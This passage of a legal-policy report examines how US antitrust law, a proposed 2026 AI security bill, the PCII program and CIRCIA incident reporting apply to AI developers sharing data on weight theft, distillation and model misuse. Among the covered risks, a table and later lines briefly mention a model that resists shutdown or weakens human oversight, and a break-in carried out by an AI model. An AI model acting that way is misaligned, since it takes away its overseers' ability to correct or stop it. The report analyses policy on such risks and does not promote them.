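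Antitrust law gives AI developers a reason to limit their cooperation to detection. If they share descriptions of suspicious behavior, each developer can still decide for itself how to respond. A joint plan to counter distillation might involve common bans or limits on access, which look much more like a boycott or a restriction on supply.

The Forum's other members are Amazon and Meta. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies do not belong. A distiller blocked by a member could therefore move to a developer that has received no warning. CISA 2015 does not help nonmembers, because sharing data with one company does not entitle others to receive it. The Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI in July 2025, but an official at the CISA agency said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for it, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese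 Theft* (2026).

Schnabel and Crane blame much of the caution on the way companies review antitrust risk. Whether sharing is legal often depends on detailed facts, so a security researcher who wants to call a counterpart at another company must first wait for a lawyer. Asking DOJ or the FTC to review a plan can take months. FDD, a research institute focused on national security, adds that companies worry about sharing large amounts of user data or information that competitors could use to set prices.

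Another existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers partial protection for joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple. Felstead thinks some AI safety projects could qualify. Schnabel and Crane reply that formal contracts seldom suit fast-moving research. Their objection is persuasive for an urgent call between two researchers, but less persuasive for a standing exchange run by the Forum, which has time to write rules.

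Meserole's testimony is good evidence that antitrust worries limit the Forum's work, although he represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. Schnabel and Crane concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep developers from cooperating. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is more optimistic about current law, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

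### What the July 2026 bill would change

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced S. 5105 on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored the House version, H.R. 9914. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

- exchanging information or assistance about a covered AI security risk;
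- agreeing to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI in order to reduce such a risk.

The table compares the bill's six covered risks with the 2015 exemption.

| Risk covered by the bill | Does the 2015 exemption already cover sharing about it? |
|---|---|
| A "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distills or weaponizes AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Yes for theft through a break-in; disputed for distillation |
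| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Mostly only for cyberattacks |
| AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or causes a loss of control over it | Yes for attacks on computer systems, but not for every accident |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it or shut it down | Partly: an intrusion by a model probably qualifies, but a worrying test result may not |
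| AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above | Mostly no |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation | Yes for most break-ins and software flaws; disputed for distillation |

The bill defines unauthorized access to include systematic querying designed to distill a model. That would remove much of the doubt about whether distillation counts, but only for antitrust purposes. If an American startup with no link to a covered nation distilled a harmless model, its competitors still could not use the exemption to exchange data about it.

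The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would require companies to notify DOJ in writing before they carry out an agreement to delay or limit AI. They would have to describe the risk and the proposed restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. The public could not obtain the notice through FOIA. The one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office describes notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill does not require notice for sharing threat data.

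A company that relies on the exemption would bear the burden of proving that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes only in an "insubstantial part" of the action. This could be difficult to prove in distillation cases, because a developer usually wants to protect its sales as well as national security. A plaintiff would argue that the commercial purpose was substantial, and the developer would reply that every part of the warning also served security. The bill does not specify how a court should treat an act with two purposes.

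CISA 2015 requires companies to share for a cybersecurity purpose, but it doesn't have to be their only purpose, and the law's antitrust exemption does not expressly put the burden of proof on the company. A developer sharing malware addresses would therefore do better to rely on CISA 2015 while it remains in force.

A company that receives threat data would have to use it for AI security and adopt reasonable internal controls on other uses. For example, it might keep a list of suspect accounts away from its sales staff.

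The information-sharing exemption would not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotting or exchanging price or cost information. This list closely follows section 1507(e) but leaves out customer lists and future competitive planning. A court would probably treat the omission as deliberate, which would make it legally safer for AI companies to share information about suspect accounts and warnings about unreleased models.

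A joint ban on a customer would still raise the boycott problem. However, the bill's list of excluded conduct does not apply to agreements that limit the "use" of AI. Developers might argue that they could jointly ban a distiller under that part of the bill if they first notified DOJ. The bill does not make clear whether refusing to serve one customer counts as limiting the use of AI.

The bill would change only antitrust law. If the Stored Communications Act applies, a developer would still need a basis under that Act to send its users' conversations to a competitor.

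### Is there no comparable protection today?

The sponsors of the Banks-Schiff bill say that "no comparable legal framework" lets developers coordinate against AI-specific security risks (Sen. Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Schiff's summary similarly says that no equivalent protection exists for "AI threat-sharing".

These claims go too far for ordinary attacks on AI companies. Two developers can already rely on the 2015 exemption when they share information about an intruder who tried to copy model weights or about a software flaw that a model found. Felstead also sees "some merit" in the argument that the 2015 law could cover relevant research shared between AI developers.

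The sponsors are right about several other dangers. The 2015 antitrust exemption offers little help to developers who want to exchange biological weapons test results or evidence that a model resists shutdown, and it does not protect an agreement to postpone a release. Their claim about distillation depends on an unsettled reading of CISA 2015, but that uncertainty is a reason for caution.

### The dispute over slowing development

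Developers that share a warning can each still release whatever they want, but an agreement to pause or delay releases takes away that choice, so a court may treat it as a restriction on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has described output limits between competitors as ordinarily illegal per se.

A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by dangerous test results, because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and fall on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers could not count on a court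 taking that view.

Private plaintiffs and states, as well as federal agencies, could challenge a pause. Felstead warns that companies could face years of litigation, including class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement policy.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao call the campaign "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

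This criticism is strong against slowdown agreements, because the companies that agree to a delay may profit from less competition. It is weaker against sharing the address of a proxy that distillers use. The administration itself promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation.

Schnabel and Crane argue that the two kinds of cooperation cannot always be separated. For example, an American developer might limit its model to trusted customers so that Chinese companies cannot distill it, but this achieves little if another American developer releases a similar model to everyone. They also argue that developers may want to agree on a longer period of government testing before release, since a company that waits alone could lose customers. Their institute developed an earlier proposal for such a law and advised the sponsors' offices, so they are advocates for the bill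 as well as analysts of it.

The bill guards against some abuse of these agreements by letting the Attorney General seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose or if the agreement is likely to increase AI security risks overall. But if a delay reduces those risks and the companies meet their burden of proof, the bill gives DOJ no clear way to block it for raising prices or harming smaller competitors.

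The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection or whether existing antitrust law can already accommodate them. Clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies is another option, but it could help threat sharing more than an agreement to pause releases, because the agencies already consider technical exchanges low-risk, while a court might find a pause per se illegal.

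Congress could enact the bill's protection for information sharing without its protection for delays. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill at one stage in 2026. A narrower law would let developers exchange evidence of distillation without requiring Congress to decide whether they may coordinate delays, though Schnabel and Crane would still want protection for those delays.

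## Can AI companies use the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program?

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program covers a wider range of information than CISA 2015, so an AI developer may be able to use it to tell the government about a security problem that isn't a cyber threat indicator. The program can keep a company's submission from the public, regulators and opponents in civil lawsuits. But the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure, or of a system that critical infrastructure relies on. Developers can make a good argument that some of their systems meet this test, though no agency or court appears to have confirmed it.

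### What a company can submit

The program is based on the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, part of the law that created DHS. According to a 2004 rule in the Federal Register, companies had told the government for years that they withheld security information because they feared it would become public. The President had proposed only a FOIA exemption for information about vulnerabilities, but a House committee widened the proposal and added some of the other protections industry wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The CISA agency now runs the program.

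The U.S. Code defines critical infrastructure information as information "not customarily in the public domain" that relates to the security of critical infrastructure or "protected systems". It includes information about:

- actual or threatened attacks, whether physical or through computers;
- a system's ability to withstand an attack, including security tests, risk audits and estimates of its vulnerability;
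- operational problems and solutions connected with an attack or outage, such as repairs, recovery plans and insurance.

A power company could submit a report to the program about a weak fence around a substation. CISA 2015 would not cover the report because it does not involve a computer system.

### How a submission gets protection

eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, the federal regulation that sets out the program's procedures, requires a company to send its information to the PCII Program Office at CISA or to a federal employee designated by the program's manager. An industry association can also submit information on its members' behalf.

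The company must attach an "express statement" that the information is "voluntarily submitted to the Federal Government in expectation of protection from disclosure" under the 2002 Act. It must also certify that the information is not customarily public. A company can submit information by telephone, but CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection* tells callers to follow up in writing within 15 days.

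Information sent to any other official does not qualify. An AI company could miss out on this protection by mistake, because much of the government's work on AI security now happens elsewhere. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the task force does not include CISA. A developer that briefs the task force would also need to send the same document to the PCII office to qualify for protection.

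The office treats a properly made submission as protected as soon as it arrives. It has 30 days to acknowledge receipt and point out any procedural defects, and the company then has another 30 days to fix them. The office must decide "as soon as practicable" whether the information qualifies, but it has no fixed deadline. If the office is inclined to refuse protection, the company can explain further, withdraw the submission, or ask the office to return or destroy it.

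Once the office has validated a submission, it can remove the protection only if the company asks or if the information was already customarily public when the company sent it. An official who later doubts that a data center is critical infrastructure cannot remove the protection for that reason.

Federal, state and local officials and their contractors may see PCII if they need it to protect infrastructure. Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the DHS inspector general also have access. The government may use PCII to write public warnings but must take steps to hide the source.

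### What the program protects against

The U.S. Code (2024) and the regulation provide these protections:

| Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Exemption from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws | Does not cover the same facts if someone obtains them another way |
| No direct use in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent | The company must have submitted the information in good faith |
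| No use for "collateral" regulation | The company and the program's manager can agree to it in writing |
| No waiver of legal privilege or trade secret protection | Preserves only the protection that the information already had |
| Exemption from rules on ex parte contacts | Covers the submission, not other lobbying |
| Up to a year in prison, a fine and loss of office for disclosing PCII without authority | Applies only to federal officials who do so knowingly |

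The regulation prohibits collateral regulatory use "directly or indirectly". An FTC lawyer therefore should not read a submission to work out which of the company's logs to demand in a consumer protection case. CISA 2015 leaves unsettled whether regulators may use shared information this way. A regulator of pipeline cybersecurity might argue that its rules protect infrastructure and so are not "collateral".

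Criminal investigators may use PCII to investigate any crime, while CISA 2015 lets them use shared information only for particular kinds of crime. The regulation also allows disclosure for a foreign government's criminal investigation if a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure. Companies cannot sue under the 2002 Act to enforce its protections.

#### The company's own copy

Official sources conflict on whether the program protects the copy a company keeps. The regulation extends the ban on use in civil lawsuits to "drafts or copies" that the company retains, and applies it to pretrial discovery as well as trial. But CISA tells companies on its website that the protections cover only information in the government's hands.

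The regulation carries more legal weight than a web page, but a court could decide that it goes further than the statute allows. The 2002 Act preserves anyone's ability to obtain information independently, and a plaintiff would argue that demanding the company's own files is an ordinary way to do that. The regulation would also let a company shield an embarrassing audit from disclosure by submitting it to DHS. A court may doubt that Congress intended this, so a developer should assume that its opponents can obtain the original.

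### What the program leaves out

**Independent evidence.** As under CISA 2015, regulators and plaintiffs can still use evidence that they obtain without relying on the submission.

**Required information.** A company that submits information voluntarily must still meet any legal duty to report the same facts. Information that DHS compels a company to provide cannot become PCII because it was not submitted voluntarily. In lawsuits under the securities laws, the program also does not protect statements in certain filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

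The 2002 Act gives a company no antitrust exemption and no immunity for sharing information with a competitor or an ISAC. It restricts what others may do with a submission but does not require courts to dismiss a lawsuit over the act of sharing.

The Act also does not clearly override the Stored Communications Act. Its phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" governs how officials treat information after they receive it, not whether a company may hand it over. A developer that wants to include users' conversations in a submission would still need an exception or authorization under CISA 2015.

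### Does an AI developer have critical infrastructure?

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and financial services, and none is for AI.

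AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but this does not exclude AI developers from the PCII program, because the statutory definition of critical infrastructure does not mention sectors. An asset outside those sectors could be vital enough to meet the definition, and a company within one may own many assets that do not meet it.

A data center that runs models for hospitals and banks has a fairly good claim to be critical infrastructure, especially if those customers could not quickly switch to another provider. The claim is weaker for a data center that only trains new models, because its destruction might cost the developer billions of dollars and delay its next product, but existing services would continue.

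Weight storage is harder to fit into the definition, which depends on how losing the storage system would affect the country. Theft, the usual concern, does not incapacitate or destroy the system, because the developer still has its copy of the weights. The harm a thief might do with a powerful model could be enormous, but it would not result from losing the storage system. The developer could argue that intruders who reach the weights might also delete or alter them. That argument is good if the damage would interrupt an essential service, but secure backups would weaken it.

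#### The information technology sector

An AI company might strengthen its claim by joining an existing critical infrastructure sector. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former DHS official Matt Hayden told CyberScoop that he expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, either through a new sector or through an existing one such as information technology. He also said that ANCHOR-CI, a program DHS launched in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

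Membership in ANCHOR-CI would be useful evidence that the government considers a developer important, but the developer would still have to show that the particular system is vital or supports something vital. Joining would also not automatically protect what a company tells ANCHOR-CI's councils. CyberScoop reports that key meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws, but a document still has to go to the PCII office or a designated employee to become PCII.

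The status of data centers is also unclear. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the data center industry has no designation under NSM-22, the national security memorandum on critical infrastructure. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the memorandum designated data centers as a critical part of American infrastructure. Both could be partly right if data centers are part of the information technology sector but have no sector of their own.

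*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the President create a critical infrastructure sector for AI that would include model weights. That would make a developer's case to the PCII office easier. But sectors are slow to create, and supporters of a space systems sector have so far failed to get one.

*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites unnamed critics of the proposal who say a designation would mainly increase surveillance of people who oppose AI. This may overstate its effect, since a company can report somebody to the police without a designation. But the PCII rules do give some reason for concern. A report that protesters plan to break into a data center could qualify as PCII, and the people it names could not obtain it under FOIA. Unlike CISA 2015, the 2002 Act does not require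 companies to remove irrelevant personal information.

#### Customers in other sectors

Developers have a better chance of qualifying under the term "protected system", which the text on govinfo defines as any service, system, process or procedure that "directly or indirectly affects the viability" of a critical infrastructure facility. The developer's own system therefore does not have to be critical infrastructure if a customer's facility is.

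Suppose a power company uses a model to balance supply and demand on its grid. If a failure of the model could stop the grid from working, the service that runs the model is a protected system. The storage that holds the model's weights may be one too, because the service cannot run without them. A hospital's use of the same model to draft letters would not make the service a protected system, because the hospital could keep treating patients without the model.

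The definition then says that a protected system "includes" any computer, software program or stored data. These are probably examples of things that can affect a facility. Read alone, the words would cover every laptop in the country and every file of model weights, and the first half of the definition would have no purpose.

The customer route is likely to become easier to use. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure. ARI describes AI systems that detect bank fraud and predict when grid equipment will need maintenance. However, some of these examples have little to do with frontier developers. Banks, for example, have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, since before today's chatbots existed. A developer should therefore show that a particular facility depends on its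 own model, perhaps with a letter from the customer explaining what would happen if the model failed.

### An audit of weight security

Suppose a developer hires a security firm to audit how it stores its model weights. The firm finds that one employee can approve copying the weights, although company rules require two. That is a security vulnerability, so the developer can report it under CISA 2015.

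The rest of the audit estimates that the company's defenses would stop most criminals but probably not a foreign intelligence service, sets out a two-year schedule of improvements, and includes an insurer's forecast of the losses from a theft. None of this describes a specific flaw, attack method or threat, so it probably doesn't fit any category of cyber threat indicator. But the definition of critical infrastructure information expressly mentions vulnerability estimates, risk management planning and insurance.

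The developer wants CISA's advice on which improvements to make first. It sends the audit to the PCII office with the express statement and certification, and explains that a power company uses the model to run its grid. It adds that a thief could study a stolen copy of the model in private to find attacks that work on the power company's system. The office might consider this link to the grid too remote, although the words "directly or indirectly" favor the developer.

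If the office accepts the argument, PCII protects the general parts of the audit in several ways that CISA 2015 would not. The agency must refuse a journalist's FOIA request for them, without deciding whether they count as confidential commercial information. The FTC may not use them to investigate the developer's security. If someone later steals the weights, shareholders may not use the submission in a civil case to prove that executives knew the defenses were weak. They could still question the executives and the security firm, and might obtain the developer's own copy of the audit.

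If the office rejects the submission, the developer can have it returned or destroyed. Submitting an audit therefore carries little legal risk, though officials will have read it. No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the program, but this is weak evidence that none does, because the program also keeps submitters' identities confidential.

### No expiry date

The 2002 Act has no expiration date, so the program will continue even if CISA 2015 lapses. During a lapse, a developer could also use the program for threat indicators that concern critical infrastructure or a protected system. The developer would regain confidentiality and limits on the government's use of the data, but not protection from lawsuits over sharing.

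## Will the federal incident-reporting rule apply to AI developers?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will probably require large AI developers to report a theft of model weights to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. It probably won't require them to report distillation, or a user who uses a model to attack someone else. These predictions are based on the rule the agency proposed in April 2024. The final version went to the White House for review in October 2026, and its text is not public.

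### What companies will have to do

Section 681b of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title sets out the main duties. A covered company must report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, even if the attack itself was too minor to require a report. It must also preserve relevant data and, until it tells CISA that the incident is over, update the agency when it learns something substantially new.

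Suppose a developer notices at 9 a.m. on Monday that an unknown account has moved several terabytes out of its weight storage, but does not yet know who did this or how. In its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA explained that a company need not know the cause if it reasonably believes that somebody acted without lawful authority. The report would therefore probably be due by Thursday morning.

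If CISA suspects that a covered company has failed to report an incident, it can ask the company for information. If the company doesn't respond adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and a court can hold the company in contempt for ignoring it. Section 681d of the U.S. Code sets no fine for a late report, but the proposed rule would let CISA refer a company to the officials who bar firms from federal contracts.

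A company has good reason to answer CISA's first request. Its answer gets the same legal protections as a report, but if the company waits for a subpoena, CISA may pass the information to regulators or prosecutors for use against it.

### The delayed rule

These duties do not bind any company until the final rule sets a start date. Congress gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to finish the rule, but the agency missed that deadline in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026 (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

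CISA held town halls in June 2026 to hear from industry again, and in July the government set a new target of September. The agency sent the final rule to the White House on October 1. That review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so it could last until the end of December. The rule was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), and CISA does not appear to have published it by early December.

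### Which AI companies would the proposal cover?

For the rule to apply, a company must first be in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. AI has no sector of its own, but that matters less under CIRCIA than under the PCII program, which depends on how vital a particular system is. CIRCIA's sector test only requires the company to be "in" a sector, and CISA reads this broadly. Its short list of organizations generally outside every sector includes law firms, advertising firms and think tanks. A company that sells software or computing over the internet fits fairly easily into the information technology sector.

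A company in a sector is covered if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's size limit for its industry, which depends on revenue or number of employees. A smaller company is still covered if it meets one of the rule's sector criteria. Two of the criteria for information technology could easily apply to AI companies:

- The company knowingly provides hardware, software or services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller.
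- The company sells, licenses or maintains software with certain sensitive powers, such as privileged access to computing resources.

A frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue would be covered by its size alone. If it sells models to federal agencies, it would also meet the first criterion. It would then have to report incidents anywhere in its business, even if they did not affect a federal customer.

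Whether the rule applies to a small lab depends on what the lab sells and to whom. A lab with 15 employees that sells a tutoring chatbot to families is probably below the size limit and meets neither criterion, so the rule would not apply. If the lab knowingly sold the chatbot to one federal agency, the rule would apply for as long as it kept supplying or supporting the product. A lab of the same size that sells a coding agent might be covered even without federal customers, if the agent "is designed to run with elevated privilege" on customers' computers.

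A lab that only does research is harder to classify. If it sells nothing, it might argue that it is closer to a think tank than a technology company. CISA tells companies that are unsure to consult the official plan for the nearest sector, but the current plans date from around 2015 and are unlikely to settle the question for an AI lab.

Large cloud providers would be covered because of their size, but a small firm that rents servers to AI labs might not be. Even a covered provider would have to report only incidents that seriously affect its own systems or business. If intruders exploit a flaw in a cloud service to reach a developer's files, the developer would have to report the break-in, but the provider might not. However, CISA noted that disruption to many customers could add up to a substantial disruption of the provider's own business.

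### Which AI incidents would a developer have to report?

A "cyber incident" must actually endanger an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. Under the proposal, a covered company would have to report the incident if it led to any one of these effects on the company:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operations;
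- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorized access that came through a compromised cloud provider, another outside service provider or the supply chain.

The table applies these tests to a covered AI developer.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies the model's weights | Almost certainly | Substantial loss of confidentiality |
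| An attacker tries to reach the weights but never gets in | No | The attempt had none of the four effects |
| An attacker takes over an administrator's account but copies nothing | Probably | Even brief access to a high-value system can be a substantial loss |
| A competitor distills the model through false accounts | Probably not | The weights stay secret and the service keeps working |
| A customer uses the model to break into a hospital | No, though the hospital may have to | The developer's own systems are unharmed |

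**Theft of weights.** CISA's examples of reportable incidents include deliberate theft of sensitive data by downloading it to a flash drive or an online account. That would cover weights stolen by an employee as well as by a foreign hacker. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report the theft of a small part of a model, or of an old model it was about to release for free, because "substantial" depends on factors such as the type and volume of the data. If the thief got in through a hacked contractor or a tampered software update, the developer would have to report the access regardless of how much was taken.

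A failed attempt to steal model weights can still be reportable. An intruder who spends weeks inside the network has probably caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if the developer removes them before they find the weights. Blocked phishing emails, failed logins and routine scans would not be reportable.

**Distillation.** It is disputed whether a distiller who pays for answers under a false name acts without authority. The exclusion for breaches of consumer terms does not settle this, because it is part of the definition of "cybersecurity threat", a term that the rule's definition of "cyber incident" does not use. There must also be one of the four effects on the developer's systems. A campaign that overloaded the service for hours would qualify. One that extracted large amounts of hidden reasoning might, but ordinary distillation probably would not.

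AI developers want distillation to count as a threat under CISA 2015, which would protect them when they share data about it, but they may not want a duty to report every campaign under CIRCIA. These positions are consistent because CISA 2015 covers threats that may cause harm, while CIRCIA's reporting duty covers only incidents that have already caused serious harm.

**Misuse by a user.** Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would not have had to report the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, because the attackers used its model against other organizations. Some of the organizations they broke into might have had to report it. The company that can see the most of a campaign may have no duty to report it, while each victim reports only the attack on its own systems. A request for help with a biological weapon is even further outside the rule, since it does not endanger an information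 system.

A company could also have to report a break-in by an AI model, because the definition of an incident does not require a human attacker. The rule would exclude accidents during security tests that the system's owner requested in good faith.

### What could change in the final rule?

Some of these answers are unlikely to change because Congress excluded incidents that threaten a system without actually endangering it. CISA therefore cannot require reports of failed attempts. It can still narrow the rule by covering fewer companies or limiting reports to incidents with more serious effects. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published by the law firm Wiley in October 2026, said it was unclear how much CISA had changed the proposal.

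Companies have pressed for both kinds of change. One security executive told Poireault that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* reports CISA's estimate that the rule would cost more than $2.6 billion. At the town halls, many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size test. Several warned that companies would flood the agency with reports of little value.

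According to Fein and colleagues, CISA made no promises about scope but repeatedly asked critics for specific wording and objective criteria. In the proposal, it had defended covering companies broadly by arguing that Congress had already limited which incidents they must report. If the definitions of covered companies and reportable incidents were both narrow, the agency might receive too few reports to spot a trend. This is a reasonable argument for covering many companies, but it does not show that size is the best way to choose them.

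Dropping the size test would probably make little difference to a frontier developer that sells to the government. Without the test, a large developer with no federal customers would be covered only if it met another criterion, such as the one for software with sensitive powers. The wording of that criterion matters most to small labs that build agents.

#### Duplicate reports

Companies also complained that they would have to report the same attack several times. CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule. CISA and that agency must first have an agreement to share the reports, and the proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

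An AI developer with government contracts could easily face overlapping reporting requirements. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes upcoming rules that would give contractors 72 hours to report breaches of certain sensitive government information. A developer that lost its model weights and an agency's files in one attack might have to file two reports in the same three days. Reporting the theft to the FBI would not by itself replace either report.

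CISA said at the town halls that it would coordinate with other agencies but did not promise to loosen the "substantially similar" standard. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A developer cannot tell from either statement which reports it could skip.

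#### Sensitive details in one place

Some speakers worried that CISA would collect descriptions of companies' systems, defenses and unfixed flaws in one place, where an attacker could steal them all. This concern is serious for AI developers because a full report on stolen weights might explain how the thief reached them, and the developer might need months to rebuild the storage system.

CISA acknowledged the risk and invited suggestions for reducing what reports must contain. It also noted that companies can send limited details at first and add more later, which helps them meet the deadline but only postpones the security problem. The agency's options are limited because the U.S. Code requires reports to describe the vulnerabilities exploited and the defenses in place, where applicable. The law also requires CISA to protect reports to at least the federal standard for "moderate impact"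 systems, which is not the government's highest.

### How the law protects a report

Section 681e of the U.S. Code limits what happens to a report after CISA receives it. Federal agencies may use it only for purposes similar to those in CISA 2015, or to investigate and prosecute crimes that arise from the incident. When CISA warns infrastructure operators or the public, it must hide the victim's identity. The section also protects the company that reports:

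| Protection | Required reports | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from FOIA and state public-records laws | Yes | Yes |
| No waiver of legal privilege or trade secret protection | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on using the report to regulate the company | Yes | Yes, though the wording is less direct |
| Ban on using the report as evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissal of lawsuits over the act of reporting | Yes | Probably |

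The evidence rule is unusually strong. No court or regulator may receive the report in evidence, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand it in discovery, when each side obtains documents from the other. The same applies to drafts and other records that a company creates for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. The rule therefore protects the company's own copy, while it is uncertain whether CISA 2015 or the PCII program does.

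The words "sole purpose" leave many records unprotected. If a developer's security team writes one account of a theft for both CISA and the board of directors, customers who sue could probably obtain it. They could also obtain the server logs, which existed before the report was planned. A careful developer would write the CISA report as a separate document.

CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use protects "the activities" of the company, while the ban in CISA 2015 protects only its "lawful activities". Under CIRCIA, the FTC therefore could not argue that weak security is unlawful and so unprotected. But CIRCIA's ban is narrower in another respect, because it covers only information that the government obtained "solely" through the report, not facts that a regulator also learns elsewhere.

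The ban also has an exception for regulators that expressly let companies meet their reporting rules by filing with CISA. Those regulators may use the CISA reports to regulate the companies. A developer would then avoid filing a second report but lose some protection for the CISA report, which could make this simpler option less attractive.

In other respects CIRCIA is broader than CISA 2015. It protects a whole report, including a description of the damage to the business, while CISA 2015 protects only the indicators and defensive measures in it. CIRCIA also does not expire when CISA 2015 does. But it does not protect a company that warns a competitor or an ISAC, and it has no antitrust exemption.

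CIRCIA also does not override the Stored Communications Act. Reports must include identifying information about the suspected attacker where applicable, which for an AI company might be a customer's name. A developer covered by the Stored Communications Act would need an exception, such as the one for protecting its own property, to include that name.

### Reports that the rule does not require

Section 681c of the U.S. Code lets any company report a cyber incident that it is not required to report. An AI developer could use it to tell CISA that a customer had used its model to break into a hospital. Section 681e applies to such reports "in the same manner and to the same extent" as to required ones.

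It is less clear that a court would have to dismiss a lawsuit over a voluntary report. The clause on lawsuits mentions only required reports that follow the final rule, and a plaintiff could argue that Congress deliberately left out voluntary ones. The developer has the better argument, because section 681c applies all of section 681e to voluntary reports and makes no exception for that clause.

The ban on regulatory use refers to "the covered entity", so it is similarly unclear whether it protects a small lab that the rule does not cover. It should still do so. Congress let companies outside the rule report voluntarily and promised them equal treatment, which would mean little if they lost one of the main protections.

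Section 681c may not cover failed attacks, because it applies to "cyber incidents" and CIRCIA's definition of that term excludes attacks that never actually endangered a system. A developer reporting a failed attempt to access its model weights should therefore rely on CISA 2015 to protect the indicators it shares.

Voluntary reporting does not appear to depend on the final rule, because Congress delayed only the mandatory duties. CISA introduced a more detailed web form for incident reports on November 9, 2026. The form has questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, according to Mascellino. It uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack methods, to describe attackers' behavior. An employee's theft of weights fits these questions well, but a developer may need to explain a jailbreak or a distillation campaign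 in its own words.

CISA did not mention CIRCIA in its announcement or say whether companies will use the same form once reporting is mandatory. Mascellino noted that the PCII program can protect what companies submit. A developer that also wants that protection should request it, because the program has its own conditions.

The White House is also trying to get more voluntary reports. On December 7, it told regulators to review their policies on cyber incidents and encourage companies to share information with the government and each other, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). The instruction came four days before CISA 2015 was due to lapse.

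## How confidential are the incident reports that AI laws require?

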